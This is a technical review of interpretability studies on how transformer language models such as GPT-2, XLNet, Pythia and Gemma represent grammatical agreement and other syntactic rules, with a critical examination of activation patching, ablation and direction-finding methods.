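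Leaving "that" out of relative clauses made little difference. It slightly reduced the total effect when the clause stood between subject and verb. When the verb was inside the clause, GPT-2 Medium preferred the correct verb more strongly without "that". The indirect effects, which show where in the model grammatical number matters, hardly changed.

### Two patterns across the layers

Finlayson and colleagues compared layers by measuring the natural indirect effect of each unit separately, then averaging the highest 5% of effects in each layer. Averaging over all units gave curves with the same shape but lower values. The researchers expected the effects to peak in the upper-middle layers, because earlier work with probes had found most syntactic information there.

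When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects kept increasing towards the top of the model. If anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 (the initial word vectors) and again, more notably, in the upper-middle layers. They then dropped steeply in the last few layers and reached zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns. In GPT-2 with random weights, the effects peaked at layer 0 and stayed near zero above it in all structures, so training must have produced both the increase towards the top and the upper-middle peak.

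Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has one agreement mechanism for adjacent subjects and verbs and another for separated ones, as earlier work had proposed for LSTMs. They also noticed that the highest effects were smaller when the subject and verb were separated, and suggested that fewer units might carry grammatical number in those sentences.

### Which units, and at which token?

These conclusions depend on what the researchers patched. Their units are output coordinates, so results for hidden MLP neurons could look different.

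The units could be coordinates of the whole layer's output or only of the MLP block's output. The number of units per layer can't distinguish the two, because both vectors have the same length. Vig and colleagues, whose method the study follows, define a neuron as one entry of a word's representation in a given layer, which suggests that the units come from the whole layer's output. The rising effects in sentences where the subject and verb are adjacent would be evidence that late MLPs help choose the verb only if the units belonged to the MLP block.

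The paper also does not state at which token the researchers made the replacement. Vig and colleagues patched at the word that differed between their two prompts, such as "nurse", and the equivalent here is the subject. The results also suggest that it was the subject, at least in the separated sentences. The patch must have included the subject because it had an effect at layer 0, where "The mother behind the cars" and "The mothers behind the cars" differ only at the second word. At the top layer, the model predicts the verb from the vector at "cars", so patching that vector would have a large effect. The measured effect there is zero, so the patch must have left "cars" out.

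### How much does the architecture explain?

If the patch was at the subject, the drop to zero in separated sentences is not evidence about grammar. Finlayson and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from GPT-2's architecture. Attention in each layer takes the previous layer's vectors as input. No attention block comes after the top layer, so the top-layer vector at "mother" is used only to predict the next word and cannot influence a verb that comes after "behind the cars". After "The athlete", the next word is the verb, so the top-layer vector at "athlete" directly determines the choice of verb. Any left-to-right transformer would show this contrast at the top layer, however it handles agreement.

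The constraint is easiest to see if one imagines patching a layer's whole output at one token instead of a single coordinate. Some of the results are then fixed in advance:

| Prompt | Patched token | Effect at layer 0 | Effect at the top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete | athlete | Total effect | Total effect |
| The mother behind the cars | mother | Total effect | Zero |
| The mother behind the cars | cars | Zero | Total effect |

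For "The athlete", the effect would also equal the total effect in every layer in between, because no other token differs between the two sentences. Every layer therefore holds all of the information about number. So if the study's units are coordinates of the whole layer, the rising curve for adjacent sentences means that single coordinates have more influence on the verb in higher layers, not that those layers hold more of the information. The influence may grow because the model is by then turning the subject's number into scores for particular words.

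A second reason to doubt that the two curves show two ways of representing number is that GPT-2 processes text from left to right. Its vectors at "mother" depend only on the words "The mother", so they are identical in "The mother approves" and "The mother behind the cars approves". In four of the structures, and in simple agreement too, the subject is the second word and follows "The", so for the same noun the researchers patched the same values into the same vectors. Only sentences with the verb inside a relative clause have different words before the subject.

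Later computation can use those vectors differently. When the verb directly follows the subject, the model predicts it at the subject's token, using the remaining layers. When other words intervene, attention heads at later tokens have to read the number from the subject's vectors. It is fair to call these two routes, and in that sense Finlayson and colleagues are right that the model does something different once a word intervenes, but their results don't show that it encodes number in two different ways. Mueller and colleagues, who found both patterns again in several languages, also say that their results can't distinguish between two separate mechanisms and a single mechanism whose output the model uses in two ways.

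Effects could also be smaller in separated sentences because the patch misses information copied from the subject earlier, even if no fewer units are involved. By the time a patch changes the subject's vector in, say, layer 15, heads in the first 15 layers may already have copied the subject's original number to later tokens. The patch can only affect what heads copy from the subject afterwards, and the earlier copies can counteract it.

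For separated sentences, the architecture forces the effect to zero at the top but doesn't determine where the decline begins, so that point is evidence about the model. If attention had finished copying the subject's number to later tokens in the lower layers, the effect would have disappeared there. It is still high in the upper-middle layers, so later tokens still depend on the subject's vectors at that depth. For facts, causal tracing found the strongest effect at the end of the subject's name, about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL, so a noun's number seems to stay in use at its own token through more layers than factual information does.

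The earlier results on gender bias support the view that separation shapes the curve of effects across layers. In a prompt such as "The nurse said that", two words separate the profession from the pronoun that follows. When Vig and colleagues patched units at the profession word in GPT-2, the effects were strongest in the word vectors and the first layer, and rose slightly again in the middle layers. Separated agreement has roughly the same pattern, though the relative sizes of the peaks differ, and the association between nurses and women isn't a rule of grammar.

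Patching whole layers at the last token before the verb would provide the missing evidence. As the table shows, the effect there must start at zero and end at the total effect, and it increases in the layers where information about grammatical number reaches that token.

### XLNet's single pattern

XLNet didn't show the contrast. Its effects followed a similar curve in all six structures and approached zero in the final layer, like those of GPT-2 for separated sentences. Finlayson and colleagues had predicted this similarity because XLNet processes words in many orders during training. They conjecture that this training prevents it from developing a special mechanism for neighbouring words.

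Another explanation is the way XLNet makes predictions. GPT-2 predicts a word from the vector at the previous word, while XLNet uses a separate vector at the position of the missing word. Even in "The athlete confuses", XLNet's attention has to bring the grammatical number from "athlete" to the verb's position, and the top-layer vector at "athlete" cannot affect the prediction. The effects should therefore fall to zero in every structure, even when the subject and verb are adjacent.

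The problem with this explanation is that masked language models such as BERT, which fill in a blank in a sentence, also make their prediction at the position of the missing word. By the same reasoning, they should show only one pattern, but Mueller and colleagues found two in these models as well. Unless the researchers patched another token, something other than the top-layer constraint must produce the difference in masked models. One possible cause is that BERT processes text in both directions, so its vectors at the subject, unlike GPT-2's, can depend on the words that follow.

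### Are larger models more spread out?

The curves had similar shapes in all sizes of GPT-2, but in larger models the highest effects in each layer were lower and the peaks spanned more layers. Finlayson and colleagues infer that small models concentrate their knowledge of agreement in a few units with strong preferences, while large models spread it more widely.

However, the averages they compare cover different numbers of units. The top 5% of a layer is about 38 units in GPT-2 Small and 80 in GPT-2 XL. Layer width also affects the average. If both models had equally strong signals spread evenly across a layer, the average contribution of a unit in GPT-2 XL would be less than half of that in GPT-2 Small, because the layer has 1,600 units instead of 768. Larger models may well be more distributed, but showing this would require counting how many units, or what share of them, it takes to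 reproduce a fixed part of the total effect.

Mueller and colleagues later ranked the units of GPT-2 Medium by their separate effects on simple agreement, and had to patch the top 17.5% together to match the total effect. That figure is an upper limit, because patching all 1,024 coordinates of the initial word vector, only 4% of the units, also reproduces the total effect. Ranking units by their separate effects evidently doesn't find the smallest sufficient set.

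### Do different structures use the same units?

Two structures can have the same curve across layers and still depend on different units. Finlayson and colleagues therefore took the top 5% of units in each layer for every structure and counted how many each pair of structures shared. If the units were chosen at random, about 5% of them would overlap.

They wanted to know whether the overlap matched linguistic similarity, so they scored each pair of structures on seven features:

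- whether anything separates the subject and verb, and how many tokens do
- whether there are adverbs between them
- whether there is an attractor, and whether it is singular or plural
- whether the sentence contains a relative clause
- whether it contains a prepositional phrase

The scores run from 0 to 100. The researchers summed the absolute differences between these scores and the measured overlaps, so a lower total means a better match. They report the best-matching layer of each model.

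| Model | Best-matching layer | Total difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 24 | 443 |
| XLNet | 8 of 12 | 486 |
| Transformer-XL | 15 of 18 | 510 |

If singular and plural attractors count as separate structures, there are nine structures and 36 pairs, so the total for GPT-2 Medium works out to an average difference of about 12 points per pair. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 shares units between structures in a way that fits human intuitions about syntax, even though it was never explicitly taught syntax.

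The comparison somewhat favors the models. The researchers doubled the weight of the distance between subject and verb after their first scores made some structures look more alike than they thought plausible. They also chose the layer with the best match for each model. Both choices make the match with intuition less surprising, though neither creates the overlap.

In Transformer-XL, sentences with a singular attractor in a relative clause shared more units with sentences that had an attractor in a prepositional phrase than with sentences that had a plural attractor in a relative clause. The attractor's number apparently had more effect on which units were shared than the type of phrase containing it. Simple agreement also shared more units with the attractor structures than with agreement inside a relative clause. One would expect the opposite if the main division were between adjacent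 and separated subjects and verbs, since they are adjacent in both simple agreement and agreement inside a relative clause.

XLNet had the least overlap in units between structures, even though its curve was the same for every structure. If a common curve meant a common mechanism, the structures should have shared many units, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge. The shape of the curves is therefore not a reliable guide to the number of mechanisms, in GPT-2 as well as in XLNet.

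In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the overlap generally grew up to the upper-middle layers and then fell to almost zero in the top layer. In DistilGPT-2, the total difference from the similarity scores was 510 in layer 5 and 1,301 in layer 6, the top layer. The top-layer constraint would account for much of this. If no unit at the subject can affect a separated verb from the top layer, ranking the units by their effects only ranks numerical noise, and there is no reason to expect the same units to rank highest in two structures.

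### Why did attention heads show so little?

In an appendix, Finlayson and colleagues tested the attention heads of GPT-2 Small with the same swap of singular and plural subjects. They found no consistent trend. Positive and negative effects were about equally common in most structures, and their sum over all heads was usually close to zero and often slightly negative. Most of the larger effects, in both directions, were in the upper-middle layers. One head in the top layer had a small positive effect in most structures. A head in the layer below tended to favour the wrong verb when other words came between the subject and the verb. The researchers thought that these effects might be noise.

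Despite the null result, attention must contribute to agreement when other words separate the subject from the verb, because nothing else can carry the subject's number to a later token. The null result is probably due to what the researchers patched. Vig and colleagues define an attention intervention as replacing a head's weights, which determine how much it reads from each token, but they leave what it reads there unchanged. If the agreement study did the same, it would miss a head that always attends to the subject. Such a head has the same weights in "The mother behind the cars" and "The mothers behind the cars", but copies "singular" in one and "plural" in the other.

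The gender experiments suited this method better. In a prompt with two people, such as a nurse and a farmer, changing "she" to "he" can shift a head's attention weights from one person to the other. Vig and colleagues found clear effects in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, and patching 10 of the model's 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. There is no comparable reason to expect attention to move to a different word when the number of a subject changes.

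Because swapping had shown so little, Finlayson and colleagues also set each head to zero. A positive effect in this test means that removing the head moves the model towards the wrong verb, so the head normally supports the right one. The results were more consistent across structures. One head in the bottom layer always had a strong effect and always attended to the second word of the prompt. A head two layers higher always attended to the fifth. The researchers concluded that the contribution of attention in the lower layers may depend largely on word position in the prompt and little on sentence structure.

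Every prompt begins with "The" and a noun, so the second word is always the first noun and, except inside relative clauses, also the subject. The prompts therefore can't distinguish a head that attends to the first noun from one that attends to the second word. Separating the two would require prompts with openings of different lengths.

Zeroing also had positive effects across many heads in the uppermost layers. These effects appeared in all structures except those with adverbs, and some were nearly as large as those in the lower layers. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a possible sign of more abstract knowledge of structure. But these heads probably don't simply carry number to the verb, because the effects appear in simple agreement, where number doesn't have to move, and not with adverbs, where it does. Zeroing a head also removes everything else it contributes, including anything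 that helps the model predict a verb of either number.

Later work examined what attention heads write as well as where they attend, and found a much clearer role for attention. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traced agreement in Gemma 2B, a newer model, mainly to a single head that writes the subject's number into the residual stream at the last token.

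## Do other languages and grammatical rules use the same units?

Finlayson and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in English. Later researchers asked whether the units that matter for agreement also matter in other languages and for other grammatical rules, such as the one that "this books" breaks. Within a language, different sentences that require agreement share many units. Related languages share some, and most other rules share few with agreement. However, some researchers compare single output coordinates while others compare directions that combine many coordinates, and these two ways of measuring sharing can give different answers for the same model.

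### Subject-verb agreement in five languages

In 2022, Mueller and colleagues translated part of Finlayson and colleagues' English material into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They tested two multilingual models, the autoregressive XGLM (which predicts text from left to right) and the masked model multilingual BERT. They also tested a separate BERT-type model for each of the five languages.

The sentences had three structures: simple agreement, agreement across a prepositional phrase and agreement across a relative clause. Each subject and verb form had to be a single token, because there is no good way to compare words with different numbers of tokens in a masked model. This limited the study to common words and to languages with a lot of training data. All five languages except Finnish are Indo-European.

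As in GPT-2, the indirect effects in every language followed one curve across the layers when the subject and verb were adjacent and another when they were separated. The curves were similar across languages within a multilingual model but differed more between the monolingual models. Because sentences with similar curves can share few units, as earlier results from XLNet showed, Mueller and colleagues also compared the units directly.

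For each structure and language, the researchers took the 30 units with the largest indirect effects, from any layer. In multilingual BERT, two random sets of 30 units would have an 8.6% chance of sharing at least one. Within English, the structures shared far more units than chance would predict in both multilingual models. In a version of multilingual BERT with random weights, the overlap was close to zero.

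Two controls tested whether these units track agreement or just any strong association between words:

- **Word pairs.** The researchers took pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer", swapped the first words, and looked for the units that shifted the prediction from "cable" to "officer".
- **Plausibility.** They did the same with nouns and typical adjectives, such as "red apple" and "square T.V.", both next to each other and separated, as in "The apple is".

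The top agreement units had almost no overlap with the top units for either control, so they don't simply track which words tend to occur together. But they may still depend on particular nouns and verbs. When the researchers repeated the agreement test with shorter, more common words, the top units for the same structure sometimes differed. If the units tracked only grammar, the two sets should have overlapped almost completely. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that vocabulary may explain a notable part of the overlap.

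Different languages shared far fewer units than different structures within one language did. In XGLM, the overlap between languages was above chance for all structures and highest between English and French. In multilingual BERT, it was mostly not significant. An English structure in XGLM shared no more units with the same structure in French than with other French structures. The researchers suggest that XGLM has some agreement units that are not specific to any language or structure, and a larger number that are specific to one language.

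These overlaps are hard to interpret as counts of separate components. Vig and colleagues found that a coordinate often has similar effects in neighbouring layers, so a set of 30 units could contain only a handful of coordinates, each counted in several layers.

Mueller and colleagues also report two distinct sets of units, one for adjacent subjects and verbs and one for separated ones. If the patch is at the subject, the top-layer constraint makes some of the difference between these sets unavoidable in a left-to-right model like XGLM.

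### Do masked models use fewer units?

To see how many units agreement requires, Mueller and colleagues ranked all units by their separate effects and patched more and more of them together, starting with the strongest. The results for simple agreement in English were:

| Model | Type | Units needed to match the total effect | Units patched when the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masked | 1.0% | 5.8% |
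| Multilingual BERT | Masked | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| XGLM | Autoregressive | 4.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Autoregressive | 17.5% | 25.0% |

The effect often peaked well before the researchers had patched every unit, because the units they added later favoured the wrong verb. The peak generally came earlier in masked models, so the researchers conclude that, except in French, agreement is more concentrated in those models. They warn against comparing the other column across the two types of model, because the total effect in masked models was often around a hundred times smaller, and a small total is easy to match. For the BERT models, 1.0% is the smallest value they could have found, since they added units in steps of about 1%.

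Multilingual BERT's total effect for simple agreement was close to zero, but patching the best set of units produced an effect of about 340. Mueller and colleagues conclude that many of its units are highly sensitive to agreement, but that a larger number of units with weak opposite preferences cancel out their effect. On this view, tests that compare only the model's final probabilities underestimate what it has learned about grammar.

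The experiment doesn't establish this, though it is possible. Patching only the units that push in one direction creates an internal state that no real sentence produces, so a large effect there may not reflect how the model processes ordinary text. A few extreme prompts may also have inflated the average.

In XGLM, the results varied with the distance between subject and verb. For agreement across a relative clause with a singular attractor, almost every additional group of units increased the effect. The researchers infer that information for long-distance agreement is spread over most of the model's units and is more concentrated for simple agreement.

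### Sixty-seven rules in seven models

Kryvosheieva and colleagues extended the comparison from subject-verb agreement to all 67 constructions in the BLiMP benchmark, which they call phenomena. BLiMP groups these into 12 categories. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL, Gemma 3 and Mistral.

They borrowed their method from neuroscience, where researchers look for brain regions that process faces by comparing responses to faces with responses to other objects. For each phenomenon, they did the following:

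1. They ran the model on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and recorded every output coordinate of every layer at the last token.
2. They took the absolute value of each activation, which discards its sign.
3. For each unit, they used a t-test to compare its activations on the two groups of sentences.
4. They kept the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 1,600 coordinates, this is 768 units.

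This selection is correlational, since it shows that a unit's activation differs between the two groups but not that the model uses the difference. The method selects units that respond to whether the verb fits the subject. In the pair "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", it measures them at "table", after the model has read the verb. A unit that carries only the subject's number will not be selected, because the subject is the same in both sentences and so the unit has the same value. Finlayson and colleagues instead measured what influences the verb before it appears. Both teams describe their results in terms of agreement, but their units could be entirely different.

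The selected units were at least consistent across sentences testing the same phenomenon. Kryvosheieva and colleagues split each phenomenon's sentences in half and selected units separately on each half. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with about 1% by chance. As a control, the researchers randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical", and the overlap fell to 1.03%.

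### What happens without these units?

The causal evidence comes from ablation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the sentence pairs to select units, then set those units to zero. On the other half, they measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when they set a random 1% of units to zero.

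The average conceals large differences between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, four models lost between 3.92 and 5.54, and DeepSeek lost only 0.76. The gap between selected and random units also depends on how many units the researchers removed and what they put in their place:

| Share of units ablated | Replaced with | Accuracy loss, selected units | Accuracy loss, random units |
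|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
| 1% | Average activation | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

Removing 5% of all coordinates damages the models so much that it hardly matters which ones the researchers choose. The small gap in the last row is harder to explain. In five of the seven models, the average activation was so close to zero that this test nearly repeated the earlier one. The higher loss from random units therefore probably comes from the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma. Since Gemma also had the largest loss in the main test, this weakens the case that its selected units are special.

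The researchers also tested each ablation only on the phenomenon they had used to select the units. The results support the claim that these units help with that phenomenon, at least in some models, but they don't show that units shared by several kinds of agreement help with all of those kinds. For this reason, Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

### Which rules share units?

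The main finding concerns three kinds of English agreement covered by BLiMP: subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("this book", "these books"), and anaphor agreement, in which a word like "herself" or "themselves" has to match the noun it refers to. The researchers selected units separately for each kind and calculated what share any two sets had in common. They repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese, using only Gemma. In those languages, anaphor agreement again means that a pronoun matches its noun.

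| Language | Type of agreement | Overlap within the type | Overlap with other types of agreement | Overlap with other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Determiner-noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| English | Subject-verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| English | Anaphor | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |
| Russian | Anaphor | 45.9% | 26.3% | 16.6% |
| Russian | Noun phrase | 39.3% | 26.3% | 19.2% |
| Russian | Subject-predicate | 21.4% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
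| Chinese | Anaphor, number | 31.8% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Chinese | Classifier-noun | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Chinese | Anaphor, gender | 8.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

In English, each type of agreement shares roughly three times as many units with the other types as with unrelated rules. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside the models. Most of BLiMP's other categories are much less coherent. Phenomena involving quantifiers shared 2.1% of their units with one another, less than the 3.0% they shared with phenomena from other categories. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52.

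Some of the shared units may respond to any word that doesn't fit its context, whether or not the problem is grammatical. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar correct. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. They point out that this is less than the overlap between types of agreement. But it is only slightly less than the 15.3% for anaphors, and it is more than the overlap between the agreement units and those for other grammatical rules.

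The Chinese results don't support the general claim either, although the researchers present them as a replication. Phenomena within each type of Chinese agreement share units, but the overlap across types is between 0.5% and 2.5%, when about 1% would be expected by chance.

A possible explanation is that the models have units for grammatical number, or for mismatches in number, rather than for agreement as such. All three English types of agreement involve number. Chinese classifier-noun agreement, which shares the fewest units with the other types, depends instead on properties such as an object's shape or whether it is alive. Comparing number and gender agreement in one language, using otherwise identical sentences, would help to show whether the units are specific to number or handle agreement in general.

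The agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by 10.0% on average, and those for Chinese and English by 2.2%. The researchers used a benchmark of subject-verb agreement in 90 languages to test whether similar languages share more units. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 71.8% of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. For the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, the rank correlation between grammatical similarity and unit overlap was 0.46.

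That is a moderate correlation, and grammar may not be its only cause. Czech and Serbo-Croatian also have many similar words, and the study of XGLM suggests that vocabulary influences which units rank highest. A stricter test would compare languages with similar grammar but different vocabulary.

### Attention or MLP outputs?

The overlaps above concern the residual stream, which combines the outputs of attention and MLPs. In an appendix, Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the selection on the separate outputs of attention and MLP blocks. For agreement, most of the selected units were in MLP outputs. For three other groups of rules, attention outputs dominated:

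- **Filler-gap dependencies**, in which a word at the front of a clause belongs to an empty position later on. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the filler, and the gap is after "liked".
- **Negative polarity items**, words such as "any" that usually need a negation earlier in the sentence.
- **Binding**, which determines which noun a pronoun can refer to.

The researchers suggest that MLPs handle local dependencies and attention handles long-distance ones. Ranking the phenomena by their share of MLP units partly supports this. Determiner-noun agreement, which often holds between neighbouring words, is near the top, and subject-verb agreement across a relative clause is near the middle. But the highest-ranked phenomenon, which concerns negative polarity items in questions, doesn't fit the pattern.

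Units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were mostly in the final layers. Units for filler-gap dependencies and negative polarity items were mostly in the first layers. Few units for any rule were in the middle layers.

The locations of the selected units suggest, but can't confirm, that agreement depends on MLPs, as facts do, though in different layers. The appendix doesn't report what happens without these units. An MLP output at the last token can also reflect information that attention brought there in an earlier layer. The late layers may result from the method, which selects units by their response to a verb already in the input.

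### From units to directions

A model can also represent grammatical information without a dedicated coordinate. For example, the subject's number could correspond to a direction in the residual stream, so that changing it from singular to plural changes thousands of coordinates slightly. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks to compare methods for finding such directions. It used the Pythia models, a family of autoregressive models with checkpoints saved throughout training.

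Each test uses two grammatical beginnings of a sentence. The base might be "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". If b and s are the residual stream vectors at the same position in the two runs, and a is a direction of length 1, the intervention replaces b with

b + (s · a − b · a) a

This gives the base vector the source's value along *a* and leaves everything perpendicular to *a* unchanged. It is activation patching applied to a single direction. The measure of success is the change in the log ratio of the two verb probabilities, which avoids the distortions of ratio changes.

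Distributed alignment search (DAS) was the most powerful method tested. It freezes the model and trains the direction so that the intervention makes the model produce the source's answer as often as possible. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, DAS had an average effect of 10.74, compared with 3.66 for the direction found by an ordinary probe and 0.03 for a random direction.

However, DAS can create effects unrelated to what the model has learned. As a control, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts replaced the correct answers with arbitrary ones, for example "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she". After they subtracted the effects on these arbitrary tasks, DAS scored 3.34 and the probe 4.24. DAS also produced effects in a model with untrained weights. A large DAS effect is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing if the direction also works on sentences unlike those used to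 find it.

### How negation and fillers reach the end of a sentence

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts used the same model to follow two dependencies from word to word. In one of them, the next word after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can be "any", but if the sentence begins with "The" instead, it should be "some". Information about the first word had a causal effect in early layers at "that", in middle layers at "has", and in later layers at "landed", where the model makes its prediction.

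The model therefore needs attention at several depths to link "no" with "any". Information also passed through several intermediate words in the filler-gap task, where "who" early in the sentence means that "with the help of" has no object. The experiment patched the residual stream, so it doesn't show which attention heads were involved or what the MLPs contributed at each word.

Checkpoints from training showed that the model learned these routes piece by piece. For "any", by training step 1,000 the model moved the information directly from the first word to the last. "Has" had become important by step 2,000, and "that" by step 3,000. For the filler-gap task, the main verb joined the route only after step 10,000. The researchers conclude that models learn these mechanisms in distinct stages rather than gradually.

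### Do filler-gap constructions share a mechanism?

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether a direction for one construction also works for others. They compared seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses, and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". Linguists have long argued that these constructions share an underlying structure although they look different.

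The researchers trained DAS on one of seven constructions, or on six of them, and then applied the resulting direction to the rest. For example, a direction trained on "I know who the man liked" might make the model treat a sentence without a gap as if it had one. In Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, directions transferred far better to other constructions than to two controls, one of which was subject-verb agreement.

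The transfer was uneven in three ways:

- **Animacy.** It was stronger when both constructions involved people ("who") or both involved things ("what"). This held even within one construction, although linguistic theories don't usually treat animacy as part of the rule.
- **Frequency.** Common constructions tended to supply directions that worked elsewhere, and rare ones tended to benefit from them. Relative clauses were an exception. They are common, but their directions transferred poorly, which the researchers attribute to their grammatical differences from the rarer constructions.
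- **Clauses.** Directions trained on sentences with one clause worked less well when a second clause separated the filler from the gap. The effect fell at the first verb and partly recovered towards the second.

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) studies how models learn these dependencies and describes the result as a shared representation to which some constructions contribute more than others.

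The directions also transferred to constructions where the right continuation is "was", which answers part of the objection to DAS. A direction that only raised the probability of a full stop relative to "him" would be of little use there.

The controls are less informative than they appear. The direction for a filler-gap construction changes whether the model predicts an object, so there is little reason to expect it to affect the choice between "is" and "are", even if the two rules share some components. The other control compares transitive with intransitive verbs, and its two sentences don't differ in any relevant way until the verb. Before the verb, the intervention has nothing to transfer from the source, so its effect there must be weak.

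### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Evidence for sharing between languages is also stronger in a study that used directions. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined number, gender, tense and other grammatical properties in Llama-3-8B, trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. The study used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called features, often have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun".

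The researchers trained a probe for each property in each language, using the residual stream at the middle layer, and estimated which features had the largest causal effect on the probe's decision. Different languages shared up to half of their top 32 features for the same property. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The two models gave similar results, so languages don't seem to need a balanced mix in training to share features.

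Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of the probes for Llama to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it almost as much, to 64%.

All of these effects were measured on a probe, not on the model's output. Brinkmann and colleagues found that some features with a strong influence on the probe had little influence on the output, so they also asked Llama to translate sentences while they set one feature to an artificially high or low value. Changing a single feature was often enough to switch the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other properties. For some properties one feature was not enough, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. These features can therefore control grammar in several languages, but the forced values were often outside the range that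 occurs in normal text.

### Are there general syntactic units?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues argue that their results count against units that process syntax in general, and contrast this with Boguraev and colleagues' results on filler-gap sentences. But Boguraev and colleagues don't claim that one mechanism serves all grammatical rules. Mueller and colleagues don't claim this either. They tested only subject-verb agreement, so their "generic" units are general only across languages and sentence structures. None of these studies provides good evidence for a mechanism that serves grammar as a whole.

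The main disagreement is about filler-gap constructions. In BLiMP, these constructions shared only 13.2% of their top units, compared with 5.2% for other categories, but the directions learned with DAS transferred well between them. Both results can be correct because one measures overlap between units and the other measures overlap between directions.

If one rule changes two coordinates by (1, 1) and another changes them by (1, −1), the rules use the same units, but their directions are perpendicular, so an intervention along one doesn't affect the other. Two constructions could also share a direction spread thinly over thousands of coordinates. Which units rank in the top 1% for each construction might then depend on other differences between the sentences, such as vocabulary, and the two sets might overlap very little. High overlap between units therefore doesn't prove that agreement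 has a common mechanism, and filler-gap constructions could share one even if their units overlap little.

The same distinction may explain why estimates of sharing between languages vary so much. XGLM, in which most agreement units were specific to one language, is a 2021 model much smaller than Llama-3-8B. But agreement units for English and Russian also overlapped by only 10% in Gemma 3, a recent model with about four billion parameters. This suggests that much of the difference comes from comparing coordinates instead of features, not from model size, although the studies also used different languages and selected their units in different ways. Ferrando and Costa-jussà compared whole circuits in English and Spanish and found that the mechanism for subject-verb agreement was largely the same in both.

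## Does attention or the MLP carry number from subject to verb?

When other words separate the subject from the verb, attention has to carry the subject's number across them, because an MLP works on one token position at a time. The architecture doesn't determine which heads do this, whether they do it in one step, or what the MLPs contribute before and after. Studies of Gemma and Pythia models since 2024 fairly consistently find that a few attention heads in the later layers, often with one having the largest effect, bring the number to the last token before the verb, where MLPs use it to raise the score of the matching verb form.

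### The circuit in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. They used sentences from the CausalGym benchmark in which a relative clause follows the subject, such as one beginning "The executive that embarrassed". They patched values between the two sentences of each minimal pair, one requiring "has" and the other "have", and measured how much this changed the difference between the two verbs' logits.

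They began by patching whole residual stream vectors. In the early layers, patching the vector at the subject noun strongly shifted the prediction towards the other verb form. Around layer 13, the effect moved to the last token. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at "that" and "embarrassed" also had some effect. "Embarrassed" has the same form with singular and plural subjects, so attention must have copied the number there from an earlier word.

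Next, they patched the outputs of attention and MLP blocks separately. At the last token, the attention block in layer 13 had a large effect, and so did several MLPs from layer 13 upwards. Of the individual heads, head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect, followed by head 4 of layer 17. Head 7 of layer 17 worked against the correct verb.

Patching measures all the effects of a change, including those through later components. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also measured each component's direct contribution, by multiplying its output by the matrix that produces the logits and subtracting the wrong verb's score from the right one's. Most of the direct contribution came from the MLPs in layers 13 to 16. So head 7 has a large effect on the verb mainly because these MLPs respond to its output.

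A single hidden neuron, number 2069, accounted for most of the contribution of the layer 13 MLP. Gemma's MLPs differ slightly from the ones in GPT-2, because they compute each hidden neuron as the product of two numbers:

MLP(x) = (g(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_in) W_out

The symbol ⊙ means that the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A GPT-2 neuron can be strongly positive but only slightly negative, whereas a Gemma neuron can take large values of either sign. When neuron 2069 is positive, it raises the scores of "are" and "were" and lowers those of singular forms. Negative values raise the scores of "is", "has" and "was", but also those of a few plural verbs in other languages, such as Spanish "continúan".

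To connect the head to the neuron, the researchers took the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's weights in W_in. It was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, which are the signs required for the neuron to favour the right verb. They found a similar pattern for other influential neurons in later layers. The dot product fits the patching results well, but it leaves out the gate and everything else in the residual stream, so it doesn't measure how much of the neuron's activation comes from this head.

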